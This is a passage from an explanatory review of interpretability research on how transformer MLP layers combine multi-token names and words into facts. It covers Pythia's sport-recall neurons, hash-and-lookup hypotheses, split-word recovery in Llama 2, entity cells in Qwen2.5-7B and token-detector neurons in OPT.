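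Normalization could also create an excess before the GELU, without any earlier gate, if it scaled up the vector for "Michael Jordan" more than the others. Gibson's measurements suggest that this effect is modest, but they come from GPT-2 Small, not Pythia.

The experiment also covers only real athletes. A convex function produces some excess for almost any pair of tokens, so an invented name such as "Michael Duncan" would probably have some too. Comparing real and invented names would show how much of the excess reflects knowledge of the person and how much comes simply from passing a sum through GELUs.

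### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

The single-step account makes another prediction, this time about what a gate writes. If a neuron detects "Michael Jordan" and its output adds everything the model has stored about him, removing the neuron should weaken all of those facts together. Google DeepMind tested this with nine facts that Pythia 2.8B knew:

- He plays basketball.
- He went to college in North Carolina.
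- He entered the NBA (National Basketball Association) draft in 1984.
- His team is the Chicago Bulls.
- He is the majority owner of the Charlotte Hornets.
- He starred in the film *Space Jam*.
- His league is the NBA.
- He represented the United States at the 1992 Olympics.
- He wore the number 23.

For answers of more than one token, the researchers looked only at the first, such as "Chicago" for the Bulls. They ablated each of the more than 51,000 neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" position, one at a time, by replacing its activation with its average over the last name token of all 1,500 athletes. For each neuron, they recorded the change in the log probability of each correct answer. For each pair of facts, they then calculated the correlation, across neurons, between the effects on one fact and the effects on the other.

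The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympic year. This may be because both answers are years, but the team had not predicted it and had no good explanation for it. Scatter plots showed no other patterns that the correlations might have missed.

The words after the name can't explain the result. Information moves only forwards in the text, so if the text before "Jordan" is the same, a neuron at "Jordan" has the same activation whether the rest of the sentence is about his team or his college. The differences must come from what the neurons write and how later layers use it. The test therefore bears mainly on the fourth part of the AND-gate account, and a neuron could detect the name perfectly yet write only "Chicago". Google DeepMind says that if any neurons combine name tokens, each outputs only some of the facts.

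The result also counts against a simple alternative, in which early neurons only identify Michael Jordan and later layers look up the facts about him. Those neurons should matter for all nine facts, as should the gates in the original account.

However, sharing neurons between athletes makes the prediction less certain. A neuron that fires for many athletes writes their facts as well as Jordan's, and these interfere with one another. Suppose a small fraction of neurons fire for Jordan, and each supports every fact about him with a strength of 1, plus independent interference with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between two facts is then about 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.1 for s = 3.

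A model could still get the facts right with that much interference, because a hundred such neurons would give a fact a combined support of 100, against interference of about 30. A very low correlation therefore rules out gates that write all the facts cleanly, but it might not rule out a noisy version of the same scheme.

The researchers were cautious about ablating single neurons because other components may compensate for a missing one (self-repair). They also tested only one athlete, who is very famous. Facts about players who appear less often in the training text might depend either more or less on a shared set of neurons.

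### The baseball neuron

Some neurons in these layers have a recognizable role. The clearest example is neuron 6045 in layer 5, which Google DeepMind calls the baseball neuron because it tends to be more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 0.893, which means that in a random pair of one baseball player and one other athlete, it is more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time.

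A neuron that acted as a gate for one person, firing only on Babe Ruth, would score barely above 0.5 on this measure because it would not fire on any other baseball player. The baseball neuron's high score shows that it responds to a large share of the players, so it represents a category rather than a single name.

AUROC doesn't measure whether the response is all-or-nothing. A neuron that fired on 79% of baseball players and on nobody else would score about 0.89. So would a neuron whose activations formed two overlapping bell curves, one for each group. For the second neuron, even the best single threshold would misclassify about 19% of each group. The team reports a systematic difference in activation, not a clean cut-off, and a graded response fits that description better.

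The model uses this neuron, whose output raises the prediction of baseball and lowers that of football through head 20 in layer 16. Fixing the neuron at its average activation raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%.

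Replacing the neuron's activation with its average is a fairer test than setting it to zero. The average removes only the information that distinguishes one athlete from another, while later layers may seldom receive a zero from this neuron. Using the average lowers the model's performance on baseball players by about ten percentage points, which is a large drop for one neuron out of more than 51,000. But the model still usually gives the right sport, so other neurons must supply much of the evidence.

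By layer 5, three earlier MLP layers in the effective model have already processed the name, and the baseball neuron might only amplify their output. Its weights suggest that this is part of what it does. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions. Its input weights also point somewhat towards the direction that promotes baseball through head 20 (0.22) and the direction that promotes baseball over the other two sports (0.184). The neuron is therefore more active when the residual stream already favours baseball, and then strengthens that tendency.

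Many neurons in other models have this shape. Gerstner and Schütze use the term "enrichment neuron" for a neuron that adds roughly the same direction it detects. They found that enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers of all twelve gated models they studied, and suggest that they build up the representation of a concept during factual recall. The baseball neuron would narrowly miss this category under their cosine similarity cut-off of 0.5. They note that intermediate values can occur when a neuron writes something related to what it reads, such as "Dublin" after "Ireland". A neuron that reads evidence about a person and writes that person's sport would be a similar case.

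Google DeepMind tested how much of the neuron's performance depends on amplification by removing the components of its input weights along the three directions just described. The neuron's AUROC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83. (The post also gives the starting figure as 0.893.) Most of the neuron's ability to pick out baseball players therefore doesn't depend on those three directions.

This doesn't establish that the neuron computes the sport itself. Earlier layers might already represent "plays baseball" along another direction, which the neuron then converts to the one head 20 reads. To rule this out, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be built from the other athletes' vectors, about 60% of the dimensions. The neuron's AUROC on what remained was about 0.6, modestly above chance.

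This result seemed to show the neuron using information unique to each player, but one of the researchers later realized that it might be illusory. If every baseball player's vector contains a shared "baseball" direction and a lot of individual noise, even 1,500 examples may not capture the shared direction completely. Some of it would survive the removal, and the neuron could be responding to what remains. The experiment can't distinguish a neuron that looks up individual players from one that amplifies a category.

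A neuron like this should do poorly on the non-linear excess test whenever its pre-activation already contains the AND, and Google DeepMind gives it as an example of a neuron that would fail for this reason. Such a neuron can matter a great deal for a fact without being where the model combines the two halves of the name.

The baseball neuron also responds to more than baseball players. In news articles, it fired in passages about baseball and, to some extent, other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team did not study its behaviour on ordinary text in detail, but thought it fairly likely that the neuron represents more than baseball.

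These examples might be more related than they look. The researchers couldn't identify the article behind "External Links" and wondered whether it was about baseball, in which case the neuron might have been representing the topic of the page. A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goal" after "football" is evidence against American football, which would fit a neuron that lowers the prediction of football. Nobody has tested either explanation. The AUROC of 0.89 doesn't help decide between them because it comes entirely from athletes' names, a tiny part of the text the neuron operates on.

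## How several MLP layers combine the tokens by degrees

In Pythia 2.8B, most of the non-linear excess in the sport score is already present in the inputs of the neurons that deliver it, so some MLP layers must depend on the output of others. Google DeepMind tested for this dependence directly by cutting the connections between MLP layers.

### Cutting the paths between layers

Ablating a whole MLP layer would affect every later component that reads its output, so the researchers ablated single paths. To cut the path from layer 2 to layer 4, for example, they replaced layer 2's contribution with its average only in layer 4's input. The attention heads that read the sport still received layer 2's real output. The five MLP layers of the effective model have ten such paths between them.

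These cuts harmed performance significantly, especially the cuts to paths that start at layer 2. Using another athlete's output in place of the average gave similar results. Single-step detokenization predicts that none of the cuts would matter, because each neuron should compute the facts directly from the name tokens, without help from other MLP layers.

The damage was much clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, as the researchers expected when many components contribute to one answer. If the probability of "basketball" falls from 90% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still gives the right answer.

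Google DeepMind also points out another possible explanation for the damage. Layer 2 might change every name in the same way, such as by doubling the surname's vector, and later layers would then rely on that change. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 has a weight of 1 on "Michael", a weight of 0.5 on "Jordan" and a threshold of 1.5. With the surname doubled, its sum is 2 and it fires. Cutting the path from layer 2 reduces the sum to about 1.5, and it stops firing. In this example the neuron computes the whole AND by itself, although the cut makes it look dependent on an earlier layer. The team therefore considered the damage only weak evidence against the single-step account, whereas finding no damage would have been strong evidence for it.

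The non-linear excess test makes this explanation unlikely as a full account. Doubling the surname, or transforming the two tokens separately in any other way, leaves the input a plain sum. Later neurons would then have no excess before their own GELUs, apart from small effects of normalization, and the median ratio of 23% would be hard to explain.

### Hash and lookup

Google DeepMind's alternative to single-step detokenization is the "hash and lookup" hypothesis. A sum of token vectors is an awkward input for looking up facts. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith get similar vectors because they share a first name, but a shared first name is no evidence that two people play the same sport. Under this hypothesis, the early MLP layers turn the sum into a new vector, the hash, that is nearly perpendicular to the hash of every other name, even one with a token in common. Later MLP layers then map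 the hashes to facts.

The term comes from computing, where a hash function turns any input into an output that looks random.

Hashing would make false matches avoidable. If a neuron's input weights are the sum of real players' hashes instead of their token vectors, the neuron can stay off for "Michael Duncan", whose hash barely overlaps with any of theirs.

The hypothesis also fits the finding that nine facts about Michael Jordan depend on different neurons. One neuron could respond to the hashes of basketball players and another to the hashes of people who play for Chicago teams. Removing either neuron would affect only the corresponding fact.

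Under this hypothesis, all the knowledge would be in the lookup layers. Hashing only has to obscure the structure of the sum, and Google DeepMind expects that even an MLP with random weights would do this decently. The strong form of the hypothesis says that the hashing layers don't depend on the training data at all. If so, they should process famous and invented names in the same way, and nobody should be able to read an athlete's sport from the layers' output. The team doubted this from the start, because even a little further training would tend to make the hashes of familiar names more prominent and more distinct.

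### How far the layers break the sum

If a layer only adds a contribution from each name token, swapping the surnames of two athletes leaves its total output for the two names unchanged. The same is true of a single neuron's pre-activations. To test whether a layer is additive, the researchers averaged its outputs for two real athletes' names, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan", and measured the distance to the average for the swapped names, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". They then divided this by the distance they got with arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped ones. A score of 0 means that the layer is additive, and a score of 1 means that the average for the swapped names is no closer to the real average than the average for unknown names is.

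Google DeepMind reports that most MLP layers in the effective model scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with layer 2 slightly lower. The residual stream scored about 0.3 after layer 2 and 0.5 after layer 6. It changes more slowly because it still contains the original sum, and each layer adds something less additive to it.

Scores of 0.6 to 0.7 are hard to interpret without a comparison, since any non-linear layer breaks the sum to some extent. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, an untrained layer of ReLU neurons with random input weights and no bias scores about 0.38. The score rises to about 0.62 if each neuron has a negative bias that lets it fire on only about 16% of names. The trained layers in Pythia therefore break the sum about as much as an untrained layer whose neurons fire fairly rarely. This supports the idea that hashing is easy, but it isn't evidence that training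 created a special stage for it.

A layer that scores in this range also preserves much of the original similarity. In the same simplified setting, two names that share one token start with a correlation of 0.5. After a layer that scores 0.65, their outputs have a correlation of about 0.29, whereas a perfect hash would reduce it to 0.

The test can't distinguish hashing from AND gates either. A layer of perfect gates would write facts for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and nothing for the swapped names, so it would score 1. The scores do show that every MLP layer from 2 to 6 does something to the pair that it doesn't do to the tokens separately. This is further evidence against the idea that layer 2 only rescales the tokens.

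### Why the strong form fails

If the hashing layers contained no knowledge, a classifier trained on their output should guess an athlete's sport no better than chance, and accuracy should jump where the lookup begins. Google DeepMind trained a linear classifier on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the two-token athletes, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The small dataset made the results noisy, so the team repeated this with ten random splits.

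The classifier's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, so the early layers do contain information about the sport, and the strong form of the hypothesis is wrong. Accuracy jumped noticeably between layers 4 and 5. The baseball neuron in layer 5 explains only part of this jump, so there may be some specialization in lookup at that depth. The classifier was already right about 50% of the time on the plain sum of tokens, compared with 33% for guessing, because some names contain a distinctive token.

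Each MLP layer's output is also larger when the name is familiar. The researchers combined every single-token first name in their dataset with every single-token surname, then compared the real athletes with the invented names. The MLP output vectors were longer for the real athletes. Some of the invented names probably belong to well-known people, but the researchers searched for a sample of them online and didn't think this affected the result much.

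The same tokens appear in both groups, which partly controls for the effects of single tokens. However, a common first name like "Michael" occurs in more real pairs than a rare one, so single tokens could still account for part of the difference.

Surprisingly, familiar names also produced longer outputs in MLP layer 1, a layer the effective model leaves out. The team found that this layer seems to signal to later attention heads that a name belongs to an athlete, which affects whether they extract a sport, but that it isn't important for determining which sport. Different layers of one model may therefore use the same pair of tokens for different purposes.

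### Why the weak form is hard to refute

None of this rules out a weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly hash but their output also contains some information about the sport, which later layers greatly strengthen. Google DeepMind says that its evidence broadly supports this version but calls the version "extremely hard to falsify".

The weak version leaves open how much knowledge the early layers may contain, so it fits a smooth rise in accuracy, a jump at layer 5, and almost any network in which several non-linear layers gradually improve an answer. A testable version would have to specify, for example, how much more distinct the vectors of real names should become than those of invented ones, and at which layer.

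In the next post of the series, Google DeepMind describes this as a general problem with explaining how networks look up facts. For instance, the neurons might act as many weak, independent classifiers whose outputs add up to the right sport. When an experiment rules out one such hypothesis, several similar ones remain, and they are often harder to test than the first. The team knows of no efficient way to search through them.

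### Whether there is a simpler structure to find

In the same post, Google DeepMind asks whether attempts to explain the five layers failed because no simpler explanation exists. It defines pure memorization as a task in which known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out Donovan Mitchell's team.

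The argument uses a distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature describes one example or a small cluster of closely related ones, such as being Michael Jordan. A macrofeature applies to many examples, such as having the first name George. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature available to the model helps predict the answer, because the model could generalize from one that did. The values inside the network therefore can't represent useful macrofeatures, though they may represent ones that don't help. For example, Pythia's residual stream carries a first name such as "George" all the way through these layers, but this doesn't explain how the model finds the sport.

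Every neuron still has an exact description, which is a table of its outputs. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, then it represents

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

with one term for every athlete. The output of the network is a sum of such tables, and training has found tables that add up to the right sport for each name. This description is accurate but no simpler than a list of athletes and their sports. A neuron in an image classifier has a table too, but it may also have a much shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left".

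This is a good argument against expecting meaningful intermediate steps, but a weaker one against AND gates. A network with a separate gate for every name, each representing a single microfeature, would also solve the task by pure memorization, and anyone could understand it. The argument only removes a reason to expect such simple gates in a network that shares its neurons among many names.

The classifier's 50% accuracy on the plain sum of tokens shows that the sports task isn't pure memorization either. Google DeepMind calls tasks like this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "child" is an exception. A name's cultural origin might similarly hint at the person's sport. A model could represent such hints interpretably and still need an unstructured table for the exceptions. The researchers think that Pythia does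 much better than hints alone would allow.

### The MLP stage in Llama 2 7B

Llama 2 7B recombines a split word in fewer layers. To isolate the MLP's role, Busigin and Pinter used their pairs of words with a shared first token, such as "folder" (successful) and "food" (failed). Attention in layer 1 writes nearly the same vector for both words in a pair. Moving that vector from the failed run into the successful one lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92, so the difference between the runs must arise elsewhere.

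It arises mainly in the MLP of the same layer. Copying the MLP's output from the "folder" run into the "food" run closed 53% of the gap, and no other component had a comparable effect. Across all such pairs, the patched model predicted the intact word's most likely next token 26.8% of the time, up from 1.9%. The figure was 2.9% with an MLP output from an unrelated word.

However, these two words end in different tokens, so the copied vector also contains information about the last token alone. Pairs that share their last token, such as "poor" and "error", avoid this problem. In those pairs, the MLP's effect was smaller and more spread out, peaking at 28% in layer 2 and declining gradually in later layers. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that even some of this effect may come from the MLP passing on what attention had already delivered.

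They also removed MLP outputs at the last token of successful words. Removing layer 1's output lowered canonicity (the similarity to the model's vector for the intact word) from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any single MLP layer. Removing layer 0's output did comparable damage, although at that stage the last position has received nothing useful from the first token. Damage from removal therefore shows that the model depends on a layer's output, but not that the layer combines two tokens. From layer 4 onwards, removing any one MLP output left canonicity above 0.93.

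Busigin and Pinter found that in all twelve models, the relevant MLP layers come during or just after the layers where attention copies the first token. In models with rotary encoding, replacing the MLP output of a successful word with that of a failed one did the most damage in layers 1 to 4. In models with learned position vectors, the damage was spread over roughly layers 5 to 12.

In the three Pythia models tested, the vector at the last token was 80% of the way to the right word by layer 3, while processing athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B took until about layer 6. Two-token names may be harder to process than split words, but the athlete test also requires a fact about the person, while the split-word test requires recovering a word, such as "table", from its pieces.

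### Retrieval from an inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had proposed that attention first collects a word's earlier pieces at its last token, and the MLP layers then retrieve the whole word from an "inner lexicon" stored in their weights. Most of their evidence also comes from Llama 2 7B, and it includes words that the model never receives as a single token.

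One of their tests compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling the same kinds of pieces, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A simple classifier used the vector at the last token to distinguish the two groups. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, improved steadily between layers 2 and 6, and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete, it reached only 61%. Like the longer outputs for familiar names in Pythia, this shows that the model processes known combinations differently from unknown ones, and that the difference builds up over several layers.

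In another test, the researchers took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. Llama 2 7B produced the complete word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, the model didn't produce the complete word with a vector from any layer, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the lexicon.

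The evidence for retrieval comes from the MLP outputs. Kaplan and colleagues compared each output with the embeddings of the model's whole vocabulary to see which word it most resembled. For misspelled words, the correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. They also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and removed the MLP outputs only in the layers where they resembled the whole word, about 5% of layers. The proportion of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect.

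This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers used the same kind of comparison to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the damage. To avoid this problem, a second experiment split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. The model answered correctly 88% of the time with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after the removal of outputs that resembled the country's name. Those few outputs therefore matter for what the model can do with the word.

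### Does smooth scaling rule out retrieval?

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP performs a continuous transformation, which they say rules out discrete retrieval of words from a key-value store. They multiplied the output of MLP layer 1 at the last token by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity climbed smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor rose from 0 to 1, and declined beyond 1. They found no threshold, plateau or step.

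The conclusion doesn't follow from this experiment. Multiplying the MLP's output by a factor k gives

k · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

where a₁ is the first neuron's activation and v₁ its output weights. The neurons' inputs don't change, so no neuron moves towards or away from its threshold. A neuron that was fully on stays on, and the experiment merely makes its contribution larger or smaller.

Suppose the layer consisted of a single perfect gate that is on for this word. Its output is perpendicular to the rest of the residual stream and 0.8 times as long, and the correct vector is the sum of the two. If we rescale the gate's output before adding it, the cosine similarity between the new sum and the correct vector is 0.78 with the output removed, 0.96 at half strength, 1 at full strength and 0.83 at four times full strength. This smooth rise and decline has roughly the same shape as the measured curve,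 even though the gate is all-or-nothing.

The experiment tests how the later layers respond to the MLP's output. If they responded only when that output exceeded a certain strength, a step might appear. The step could still be hard to detect in an average over many words, because steps at different places would blur into a smooth curve.

The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. They call their lexicon "soft" to contrast it with a key-value dictionary. They mean that the model combines several vectors to form a word, possibly in more than one layer.

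Retrieval can be continuous rather than all-or-nothing. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes how to construct an MLP that stores facts as pairs of keys and values. Given an input q, the MLP returns a weighted sum of all the stored values, where each value's weight depends on the similarity between its key and q. If q matches a stored key, one weight is large and the others are small, so the sum is close to the right value. This is a design for an MLP, so it isn't evidence about what Llama has learned.

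### An experiment that could find thresholds

To find thresholds inside the MLP, an experimenter has to vary what goes into it. Busigin and Pinter's words provide a convenient way to do this. For "error" and "poor", which both end in "or", one could replace the attention output of layer 1 with a mixture,

(1 − t) · attention(err) + t · attention(po)

and raise t from 0 to 1 in small steps, while recording the activation of every neuron in the MLP. The normalizing scale should stay fixed, so that each neuron's weighted sums change in a straight line.

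A ReLU gate for "poor" would stay at zero until t passed some value and then begin to rise. But Llama's neurons are gated, and a gated neuron can compute an AND by multiplication, without a threshold. If its gate weights respond to "or" and its other input weights respond to "po", its output rises linearly with t, as it would for a neuron that only adds. Distinguishing the two requires a second series with a different last token.

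| Neuron | Output at t = 0, 0.5 and 1, last token "or" | The same with another last token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU gate, threshold 1.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated neuron (plain product) | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Neuron that only adds | 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The adding neuron responds to "po" by the same amount whatever the last token is. The other two respond to "po" only when the last token is "or", and only the ReLU gate has a threshold. Neurons have to be recorded individually, because thousands of thresholds at different values of t would add up to a smooth total.

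Busigin and Pinter replaced one word's attention output with another's, so they tested only t = 0 and t = 1. They measured the effect at layer 30, where the responses of individual layer 1 neurons are no longer visible. An experiment that records neurons wouldn't need a single-token form of the word for comparison, so it would also work for "Michael Jordan".

### Binary switching in GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) argues that MLP layers contain binary switches, which might surprise someone who has read only the scaling result. The preprint studies GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and focuses on layer 11, the last of the model's twelve layers.

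Balogh found the linear function that best predicts the MLP's output from its input. The non-linear part of the output is what this function fails to predict, and Balogh asked which tokens have a large non-linear part. In layer 11, seven neurons are active for most tokens. An eighth, neuron 2123, is active on 0.5% of tokens where all seven are active and on 94.7% where none is. Removing the whole MLP layer raises the model's perplexity by 10.1% on tokens where all seven are active and by 43.3% where none is. Removing neuron 2123 alone changes almost nothing, so the neuron indicates which tokens depend on the layer but doesn't control what the layer does.

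The case for calling this binary comes from a test in which Balogh used eight neurons to predict whether a token was in the quarter with the largest non-linear part. Using only whether each neuron was on or off gave 79.2% accuracy, and using the exact activations gave 78.8%. Always answering "no" would give 75%, so neither version predicts much. The exact activations were better at predicting the size of the MLP's output, explaining 36% of the variation compared with 22% for the on/off values. Balogh therefore describes the layer as a hybrid in which binary decisions determine which tokens need non-linear processing and continuous values determine how much.

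Balogh also reports that polynomials fit the non-linear part badly, and takes this as evidence that it isn't a smooth function. But these polynomials used 50 input dimensions, and they could fit just as badly if the layer were adding up thousands of smooth curves in different directions.

These findings are consistent with early layers combining tokens by degrees. The group of seven neurons and its counterpart exist only in layer 11. In layers 1 to 3, Balogh found a single neuron per layer that is usually on for tokens with a slightly non-linear output, and in layers 4 to 6 he found no such organization. The ablations covered only layer 11. More importantly, Balogh counted a neuron as on whenever its output exceeded 0.1 and did not check which combination of inputs had turned it on. A neuron that fires on every "Jordan" would therefore look just as binary as one that fires only on "Michael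 Jordan".

Balogh didn't find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, and suggests the pattern may result from a small model's limited capacity. But the tables for the larger models use GPT-2 Small's neuron numbers, which refer to unrelated neurons in those models. Balogh leaves the search for each model's own switching neurons to future work, so we don't yet know whether larger models have them.

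## Neurons that respond to one word or one person

The best evidence for dedicated neurons comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and larger model than Pythia 2.8B. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) describe single neurons in this model that each seem to represent one person, place or film. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The baseball neuron in Pythia, by comparison, responds to a whole category of people.

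### How a neuron becomes an entity cell

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata. For each one they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and then gave the neuron a score:

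score = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across the entity's prompts)

If a neuron's activations on two prompts are 9 and 11, the average is 10, the standard deviation is 1, and the score is 100. If they are 5 and 15, the average is the same but the score is only 20. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate cell for that entity.

The score doesn't compare one entity with another, so a neuron that responded to every American president could rank first for all of them. But entities rarely shared a top neuron. The paper's appendix lists 197 different neurons for the 200 entities, which is good evidence that the method finds something more specific than a category. However, the researchers used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can also score highly because its two activations happen to be almost equal.

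In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidate cells are in the first six of 28 layers. The score may contribute to this, because early in the model the vector at "Trump" has picked up little from the words before the name, so activations there vary less between prompts. But the score can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found candidates across a wider and deeper range of layers in four models from other families.

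### Reversing and activating the cell

To test whether the model uses a cell, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and asked the model for facts about the entity. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal, using unfamiliar names to see how the model answers when it doesn't know the person. When they multiplied the activation of the Obama cell (neuron 10941 in layer 2) by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss of recall for the entity without general damage to the model.

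Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is much harsher than removing the neuron, because it then subtracts three times what it normally adds. If four neurons each add one unit of an "Obama" direction, removing one leaves three units, but multiplying its activation by −3 leaves none. A neuron that normally supplies a quarter of the signal could therefore stop recall completely. The result shows that the neuron writes something the model uses for facts about Obama, but not that the model depends on this neuron alone.

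The second experiment tested whether the neuron is enough to produce facts about an entity. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities. They then set a single neuron to a value typical of the entity whose name they had removed. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. With the real name present, the model could answer 109 of 262 questions by this standard, and the researchers used those 109.

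| Vector at "X" | Questions answered |
| --- | --- |
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

Setting one cell worked for 41 of 79 entities, and setting several of the highest-scoring cells together worked for 42. This fits the fourth part of the AND-gate account better than the results for Michael Jordan in Pythia, where different facts depended on different neurons. But this experiment used only two questions per entity, so it is a much less thorough test of whether one neuron gives access to all the facts the model stores about someone.

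The researchers also chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity. They tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the normal difference between that entity and the average, and kept the best. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would. At 200 times the normal difference, the experiment tests what the neuron's output direction can do, which may be far more than the neuron does when the model processes the name.

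### Other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, still has the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. The evidence is weaker in Qwen3-8B, where 42 entities had both a cell that passed the ablation test and a correct answer with the name present, and weaker still in models from other families.

| Model | Cells that passed ablation (of 200) | Of those, passed activation |
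| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo's success rate in the last column is as high as Qwen's, but its cells seem less specific, because reversing one also reduced recall for the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data might explain why its cells are so clear, but nobody has tested this. Entity cells may be a peculiarity of one model family rather than the usual way language models recognize names.

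### Whether an entity cell is an AND gate

The Obama cell also ranks first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama". Another cell ranks first for both "FBI" and its full form, and a third for "Paris" in several scripts. A threshold on one pair of token directions can't explain this. "Federal Bureau of Investigation" ends in a common word and shares no token with "FBI", so a neuron that responds to both probably reads a representation that earlier layers built. The FBI cell is in layer 2, so three attention layers and two MLP layers come before it and could have built that representation.

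The evidence from the other two examples is weaker. A neuron could recognize "Paris" in several scripts by giving a large weight to each version as a current token. Most variants of Obama's name presumably still contain "Obama", which nearly identifies him without a first name. A neuron that fired on "Obama" after any word would pass both the spelling test and the ablation test, because the ablation control was Trump, whose name shares neither word. "Michelle Obama" would be a harder control because it shares the surname.

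The appendix contains some evidence that the last word alone drives certain neurons. "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" have the same top neuron, as do "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The Madrid neuron passed the ablation test for both the city and the football club, so passing doesn't show that a neuron is specific to one entity. But the previous word clearly makes a difference for some names. "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons in different layers, and both "New Mexico" and "New Jersey" have neurons that passed the test.

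Most of the names don't require an AND. Of the 82 people and places whose cells passed the ablation test, 56 have one-word names, such as Paris, Spain or Peter. Some of those words may consist of several tokens, but the common ones are probably single tokens, which a neuron can recognize without combining anything.

Other evidence could still show that some entity cells are AND gates, and the easiest to check is each cell's layer. All 16 candidate cells in layer 0 failed the ablation test, so every cell that passed comes after at least one other MLP layer. The best candidates are the layer 1 cells for two-word names, such as Donald Trump, Al Gore and San Francisco, because only one earlier MLP layer could have combined the words.

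The input weights of those neurons would be more informative. Qwen's neurons are gated, so a neuron could read "Trump" with one set of weights and "Donald", which attention copies from the previous position, with the other. If both sets instead point mainly along directions that layer 0 neurons write for the whole name, the neuron is reading a result that layer 0 already computed. An experiment could settle this by replacing only the layer 0 MLP output that the neuron receives for "Donald Trump" with the average output for "Trump" after other first names. A true AND gate would still fire because it would still receive both tokens, while a neuron that reads the combined name from layer 0 would not.

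### Token detectors in OPT

An earlier study, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), found neurons that respond very cleanly to single tokens. It examined OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is off when its activation is zero. The researchers ran more than 5 million tokens of varied text through the models and recorded only whether each neuron was on or off.

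They called a neuron a token detector if it met three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the times it is on.
2. It is on at least 95% of the time when one of its detected tokens appears.
3. The tokens that meet the second condition together account for at least 95% of the times it is on.

These conditions are strict because even a tiny activation on the wrong token counts against the neuron. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Most detect several forms of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". Together they cover no more than 1,500 tokens in any one layer but more than 10,000 across the model, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not.

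Larger models generally have more token detectors. In models with 13 billion parameters or more, many appear in the first layer, while in smaller models the number rises with depth and then falls. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, and its neurons don't show the same selectivity. Voita and colleagues point out that this model normalizes the residual stream after each attention and MLP block instead of before.

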